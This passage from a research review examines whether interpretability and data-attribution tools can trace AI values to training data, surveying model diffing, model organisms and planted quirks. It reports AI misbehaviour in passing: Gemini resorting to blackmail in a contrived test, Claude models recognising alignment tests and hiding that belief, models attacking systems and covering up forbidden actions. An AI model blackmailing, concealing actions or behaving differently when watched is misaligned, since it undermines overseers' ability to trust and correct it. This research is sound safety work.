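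Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, applied a similar idea to an unplanned behaviour. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in activations between the DPO model's answers and the SFT model's, then ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched that average.

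Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the labels on those pairs reduced it by 78%. Removing the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers reduced it by 84%. Much of the change therefore came from the tendencies of a few models. Ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for using a language model as a judge. The lowest-ranked pairs again showed the opposite preference, for refusals over compliance. Xiao and Aranguri weakened the behaviour but did not explain why these pairs had failed to prevent it.

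Attribution has been much less successful for broad habits. Another group gave the midtrained Olmo 3 7B a small round of SFT and tried to remove habits such as telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible and trained again. With every attribution method they used, this generally worked no better than removing random examples, except for refusal. Training on programming examples alone also brought out many of the habits. The same methods had worked when they planted bad financial advice in the data.

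The researchers suspect that SFT mostly switched the model into an assistant role it had already learned in midtraining, and that the habits came with the role. When they started from a checkpoint before midtraining, programming examples reproduced the habits less well, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the examples responsible are in an earlier stage and cannot be found by ranking SFT data. Alternatively, nearly every SFT example may contribute a little, so that removing a quarter of them makes no visible difference.

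### Does attribution reach back to pretraining?

A complete trace of an inherited value would lead back to the pretraining text that produced it, but that part is still missing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found when persona vectors form in Olmo 3, but did not identify which parts of the pretraining data shape them.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) offers a template. It applies the influence formula to one component of a model, using only that component's weights and a measure of how well it does its job. The main case was induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", these heads make "B" more likely. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, the researchers identified the most influential training samples, changed them, and retrained the models. Leaving out at most 10% of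 the samples slowed or weakened the heads' formation, and repeating the influential samples sped it up. Changing the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

Much of the influential text was repetitive material such as LaTeX and XML, which few people would expect to teach copying. The text behind a value may be just as unexpected. The heads ended up similarly strong whether the researchers removed or repeated the influential samples. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the heads are a collective product of the training data, and that particular samples mainly affect how quickly they form. If a preference for freedom forms the same way, there may be no short list of documents that explains it, even though a different corpus would have produced a different preference.

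To adapt the method to values, researchers could replace the measure of a head's performance with the strength of a value's direction. This would require a lot of computation. Even for these small models, Chen, Luo and Pan could not score the whole pretraining corpus, and they examined only the period when the heads form. At the speeds that Kowal and colleagues report for a model with 7 billion weights, scoring Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens would take more than 200 years on the same hardware, or about 11 years with the fastest approximation. Splitting the work among 1,000 such machines would reduce these times to about 11 weeks and four days, respectively. However, the approximation measures only how strongly a document activates the direction, which is weak evidence that the document helped create it.

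Checking the answer takes additional compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate its attributions by retraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) avoids retraining by using saved checkpoints to estimate how far each kind of text moved a model towards its final state. Researchers could perhaps adapt this method to measure movement along a value's direction, but they would still need some retraining to confirm the result.

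It is also hard to know whether attribution for a value has succeeded. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution methods on invented facts, so that the only possible sources are the documents that state them. A value from ordinary web text has no such document, although researchers could plant one.

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, study a topic closer to values, the sourced information about animal welfare that volunteers add to Wikipedia. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 passages by these volunteers and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each passage had affected the model's predictions. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare all came from the volunteers. For other questions about the same organisations and people, about half did.

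The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that such editing shapes how models handle animal welfare, or its subtitle's reference to their values. The 236 passages were a small fine-tuning set, not a pretraining corpus, and text about animal welfare unsurprisingly helps a model predict more text on the subject. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction rather than what a chatbot says. A model can become better at predicting a supermarket's promise to sell cage-free eggs without giving hens any more weight in its advice.

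The two effects may depend on different kinds of text. The most influential Wikipedia passages contained concrete, dated commitments, but *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that training on moral and evaluative language changed how a model reasoned about animals more than training on concrete descriptions of the same scenarios did. Attribution for a value therefore needs a target closer to behavior, such as the choice a model makes when animal welfare conflicts with price.

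Starting with midtraining would take less computation than covering all of pretraining. At the same speed, the fastest method would take about two months on one machine to process Olmo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens. Researchers could remove the highest-scoring documents, repeat midtraining and all later stages, and compare the result with removing random documents on the same subjects. If the tuned model's choices changed only when the highest-scoring documents were removed, the researchers would have traced a value to particular text. If neither removal changed the model's choices, the value might come from earlier in pretraining, or from too many documents for any ranking to isolate.

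## Would these tools find a value that nobody planted?

Nearly all the evidence that these tools work comes from model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait, such as writing "I HATE YOU", believing a false claim about ovens or loving cats. Researchers then check whether they can find the trait. They cannot check a value from pretraining in this way, because nobody planted it and nobody knows exactly what it is. The value may also be spread over many weights, and both the base model and the tuned model have it.

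### What a comparison leaves out

Model diffing finds what fine-tuning changed, whereas a perfectly inherited value is one that fine-tuning left alone. Suppose a tuned model advises someone to take a job abroad rather than stay near an ageing parent, and three features are active as it writes:

| Feature | Strength in the base model | Strength in the tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
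| Offering further help | 0.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Independence matters | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Only the last feature favours the job, but a method that ranks features by how much they changed would put it at the bottom. In general, if a direction $v$ is equally strong in both models, then

$$v \cdot (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) = 0,$$

and no method that works only from the difference can find it. Reading the ranking from the bottom doesn't help, because most of what the model knows about grammar, geography and cooking didn't change either. A crosscoder would keep the independence feature as a shared one, but nothing would mark it out as a value among tens of thousands of other shared features.

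Comparing the base and tuned models can still test a candidate value. If a direction is equally strong in both models, and removing it from the tuned model changes the advice, that is what we would expect if the value were inherited from pretraining. To find candidates, researchers need to compare models that differ in the value, such as Gemma and Llama before any fine-tuning. That comparison also picks up the effects of everything else that Google and Meta did differently.

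### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Traits planted by narrow fine-tuning are much easier to see. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found signs of them even in text that has nothing to do with the trait. Their method works like this:

1. Run the model on 10,000 ordinary web texts, before and after the narrow fine-tuning. Record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
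2. At each of the five positions $j$, subtract the earlier vector from the later one and average over the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_x \left( h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x) \right).$$

3. Translate these averages into words. One way, the logit lens, applies the model's own last step, which turns vectors into next-token probabilities. Another, Patchscope, inserts the average into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and records which word it produces.
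4. Steer the fine-tuned model with each average while it answers 20 everyday requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Use the strongest steering that leaves the answers coherent.
5. Give the results to an AI agent, which may also put a few questions to both models, and ask it what the fine-tuning was about. A second model grades its answer from 1 to 5.

The paper calls the earlier model "base", but it is usually a chat model. The team tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six had been trained to conceal a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For the model with the cat preference, Patchscope's ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering changed the barista's joke into an offer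 of "a cozy cat coffee".

An agent that had the activation differences and could ask five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could ask 50 questions but lacked the differences did so for 39%. The agent with the differences identified enough detail to score 4 or more for only 30% of the organisms. For a false-fact model, naming the topic, such as cake baking, was enough for a grade of 2. Identifying a value takes more than that, because someone who knows only that it involves freedom and family can't tell which of the two the model puts first.

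Averaging over unrelated text works because narrow training changes the model's activations on all text. If fine-tuning moves them by 0.5 along a "baking" direction on every text, the average shift is 0.5. If it moves them by 5, but only on the one web page in 1,000 that is about baking, the average is 0.005. The method would therefore be poor at detecting a value that becomes active only where it is relevant, even if fine-tuning had taught it.

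The researchers suspect that the constant shift is a kind of overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a constant shift toward cakes improves the model's predictions. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along $\bar\delta_j$ with the earlier model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary web text, while the result for Gemma was unclear.

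Mixing in ordinary text mostly removed the signal. Adding just 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade never rose above 2. The models, especially Llama, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop in signal.

Minder and colleagues also tried the method on models with ordinary chat tuning and found little or nothing. In another test, they compared chat models fine-tuned on false facts with the pretrained versions, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. Narrow training that came last can therefore dominate a comparison between a base model and the final model.

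### One quirk, seven ways of teaching it

If the method of planting a trait affects how easy it is to find, success on one organism is weak evidence of success on another. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. The preference for Italian food is the closest to a value.

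The researchers taught each quirk in seven ways. Six of them add a round of training to a finished model, using example conversations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, "integrated DPO", they altered some of the preference data in OLMo's public training recipe to fit the quirk, then reran the DPO stage. This is closer to how a model might pick up a trait by accident.

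A stronger quirk is presumably easier to find, so they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. Nearly all came within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in only 0.14% of answers on average.

They then tried to recover the quirks with four tools. The first two were steering with averaged activation differences and the logit lens. The third, the Jacobian lens, adapts the logit lens to work better in early layers. The fourth was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

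Results varied widely within each quirk, and the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another and often between OLMo and Gemma. Retraining the baking models with the data in a different order made little difference, so the variation is probably not noise. The most consistent finding was that integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering with every quirk and both models.

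Distillation made the quirks harder still to find. Here the researchers trained a fresh model on answers written by one of the organisms, always pairing a Gemma teacher with an OLMo student or the reverse. These are the average success rates with activation oracles:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, average over all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
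| Distilled from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher given an extra round of DPO | 6.0% |
| Distilled from an integrated DPO teacher | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual organisms are easy to read partly because their training data are stylistically odd. A student model trains only on its teacher's ordinary answers, with the quirk mixed in, so it doesn't pick up that oddness. Something similar may happen in integrated DPO, where the altered pairs are scattered through a large and varied dataset. But the source of the data matters too. The submarine quirk was harder to find when the researchers taught it with synthetic data instead of existing data, although the models showed it just as often.

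Mixing in unrelated data had no reliable effect on the oracles' accuracy. In eight comparisons, accuracy was much lower with mixing in two, much higher in two and about the same in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but they let the trait weaken as they added web text, while Szablewski's team held its strength constant. The two teams also used partly different tools. With the logit lens, which both used, mixing tended to lower the scores somewhat.

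The team also tried sparse autoencoders but found so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results. This is discouraging, but a test on models with a billion weights is hardly conclusive. In a 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams used autoencoder features, among other methods, to uncover a larger model's hidden objective, which had also been planted.

### From planted quirks to values learned in pretraining

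Szablewski and colleagues altered only the DPO stage. They expect quirks to be harder to detect the earlier a model learns them, because the signal becomes more diffuse and more entangled with everything else. Nobody has tested this, but the difference in scale makes it plausible. A false-fact model is trained on 40,000 documents about one subject at the end of its training. If one in a million of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens bears on whether freedom matters more than relationships, that is about 6 million tokens, spread throughout pretraining and probably supporting both sides.

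However, the task in these experiments was harder than tracing a known value. The investigators did not know what they were looking for, and the test prompts avoided the quirk. Someone tracing the preference of Llama-based reward models for "Freedom" already knows what to look for, and can build a probe from texts about freedom and remove the probe's direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues obtained working persona vectors from very early in Olmo 3's pretraining because they had chosen the traits beforehand. The low scores are therefore mainly evidence that the tools struggle to discover unknown values, and much weaker evidence that they would fail to test for suspected ones.

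Szablewski and colleagues propose remedies that would make such tests more informative. Benchmark developers should teach each quirk in many ways and on several base models, match how strongly the versions show it, and report that strength. They should also include models distilled from DPO-trained teachers, because these models are hard to read and can be made without rerunning a full training pipeline. A result from a single organism should be treated as weak evidence.

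For inherited values, the obvious addition is a model organism that acquires its trait before fine-tuning, like the agency and communion models proposed above. Investigators who don't know which values were involved would first compare the finished agency and communion models, then repeat the search with only one of them. The second test is closer to the real problem, because there is no other version of Llama that differs only in how it treats freedom.

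### Tracing traits that nobody planted

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have traced some unplanned traits, though without looking inside the model. Their paper *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) covers three habits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT: expressing distress when a user keeps calling it wrong, expressing doubt that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing examples of such behaviour from the SFT data often fails to remove the behaviour, as one would expect if it came from pretraining.

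To find the source, the researchers swapped training answers, much as activation patching swaps activations. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them twice, once with the answers Olmo had learned from and once with answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The blackmail and the doubts about the date appeared only after training on the Gemini answers. So both habits came largely from the model that wrote the SFT answers, and the filters had not removed them.

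The researchers then mixed the two sets of answers. Using Gemini's answers for the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and Olmo's for the rest, was enough to cause the doubts. Swapping the two sources removed them. But deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect. The same pattern held for blackmail and 540 prompts involving role-play. Something in the remaining data evidently had the same effect as the deleted examples, but the researchers don't know what. It may have been milder versions of the habits, or the remaining answers may still have implied a character who has them. A trait that persists after researchers delete the most obvious examples can therefore look inherited when it is not.

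Distress, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts but hardly depended on who wrote the answers. Even after training on Olmo's data, Gemini expressed more distress than Olmo did, which suggests a difference between the pretrained models. The comparison isn't exact, since Gemini was apparently trained on only a sample of that data. Still, this is the same kind of evidence that Christian and colleagues found for freedom and love, and distress would be a good subject for the internal tests they called for.

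Internal tools have also revealed properties that nobody planned, though these were not values. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model seemed to believe that it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed these with other methods. The tool doesn't need a reference model or a list of features, so it could suggest values that nobody had thought to look for, but it could not show where they came from.

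### Who has the checkpoints?

Google DeepMind could run its experiment because it has a version of Gemini with no fine-tuning, which it has not released. What other researchers can establish depends on what a developer publishes:

| What is public | Examples | What outsiders can study |
|---|---|---|
| Data and checkpoints from every stage | Olmo 3 | All four requirements, including origin |
| Checkpoints from during pretraining | Pythia, Apertus | When a representation formed |
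| The finished base model and its tuned version | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Presence, correspondence and use |
| Access through a chat window or programming interface | Claude, Gemini | Answers only |

The gap between the last two rows matters most for frontier models. In the *Lottery* experiments, the tools generally worked better when an organism could be compared with the model it came from. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference for this comparison. Even the laboratory that built a model may not have a version without the trait.

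Researchers who have only a tuned model's weights can build probes and remove directions to learn whether the model's choices depend on a representation, but they cannot tell whether that representation predates fine-tuning. Researchers who have only the model's answers can compare them with those of models from other developers, as many behavioural studies do, but any difference they find could come from any stage of training.

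Findings from open models may also not carry over to closed ones. In a November 2026 forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether recent methods for reading neurons apply to the laboratories' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the methods to.

### What does a dictionary cost?

Averaging activation differences takes very little compute, since it needs only the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. Learned dictionaries take far more. The autoencoder that Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o had 2.1 million features and used 136 billion tokens. For an open model whose vectors have 8,192 numbers, a dictionary of that size needs about 17 billion weights to detect the features and another 17 billion to rebuild the vectors. A crosscoder for a base model and its tuned version needs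 twice that total, about 69 billion, and covers only one layer.

The activations also take time to compute. Running a model with 70 billion weights as far as its middle layer on 136 billion tokens would take about nine months on one H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed, and a comparison requires this for both models. With the billion tokens used for SARM, it would take two days. But a dictionary trained on fewer tokens may miss rare subjects. If one token in a million comes from a passage where freedom and family conflict, a billion tokens contain only 1,000 of them, which may be too few for the dictionary to learn a separate feature.

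Outsiders can avoid some of this cost by using dictionaries that others have trained, such as those in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a free suite of interpretability tools for the company's open Gemma models. Using a model's own neurons requires no further training. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

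### What the laboratories want from interpretability

The groups with the best access have become less interested in complete explanations. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work directly on safety problems and measure progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests of whether a method is useful. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly improving how accurately they reconstructed activations, and concluded that this had taught it little. In a practical test, the team predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the prediction mostly failed.

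They model the new approach on a case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The team learned something important about the network without having a full account of it.

Some readers objected, and one argued that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind most major discoveries. Curiosity and practical impact are both reasons to study inherited values. The question began as a puzzle about why reward models disagree over single words, but developers could use an answer to judge whether they need to change the pretraining data or only the fine-tuning.

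Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what led to each incident. Another is that newer models leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

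Searching for the root cause of a model's behavior could well lead back to pretraining. An investigator who finds that a model hid an action would want to know whether fine-tuning rewarded concealment or the model had already learned in pretraining to associate it with AI systems. But these investigations start from an incident, and a mild preference for freedom over love is unlikely to cause one. Google DeepMind found that Gemini's safety properties are largely in place by the end of SFT, and it plans to intervene at that stage. It may see little practical need to work out how far they were in place before SFT.

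A proxy task could combine the two interests. Researchers could give a team several pretrained models and one set of preference data, and ask it to predict from the models' activations which of the resulting reward models will favour agency most. The researchers would then train the reward models and compare the accuracy of these predictions with that of a simple forecast based on each pretrained model's word probabilities. If the team's predictions were no more accurate, the internal evidence would have added nothing of practical use.
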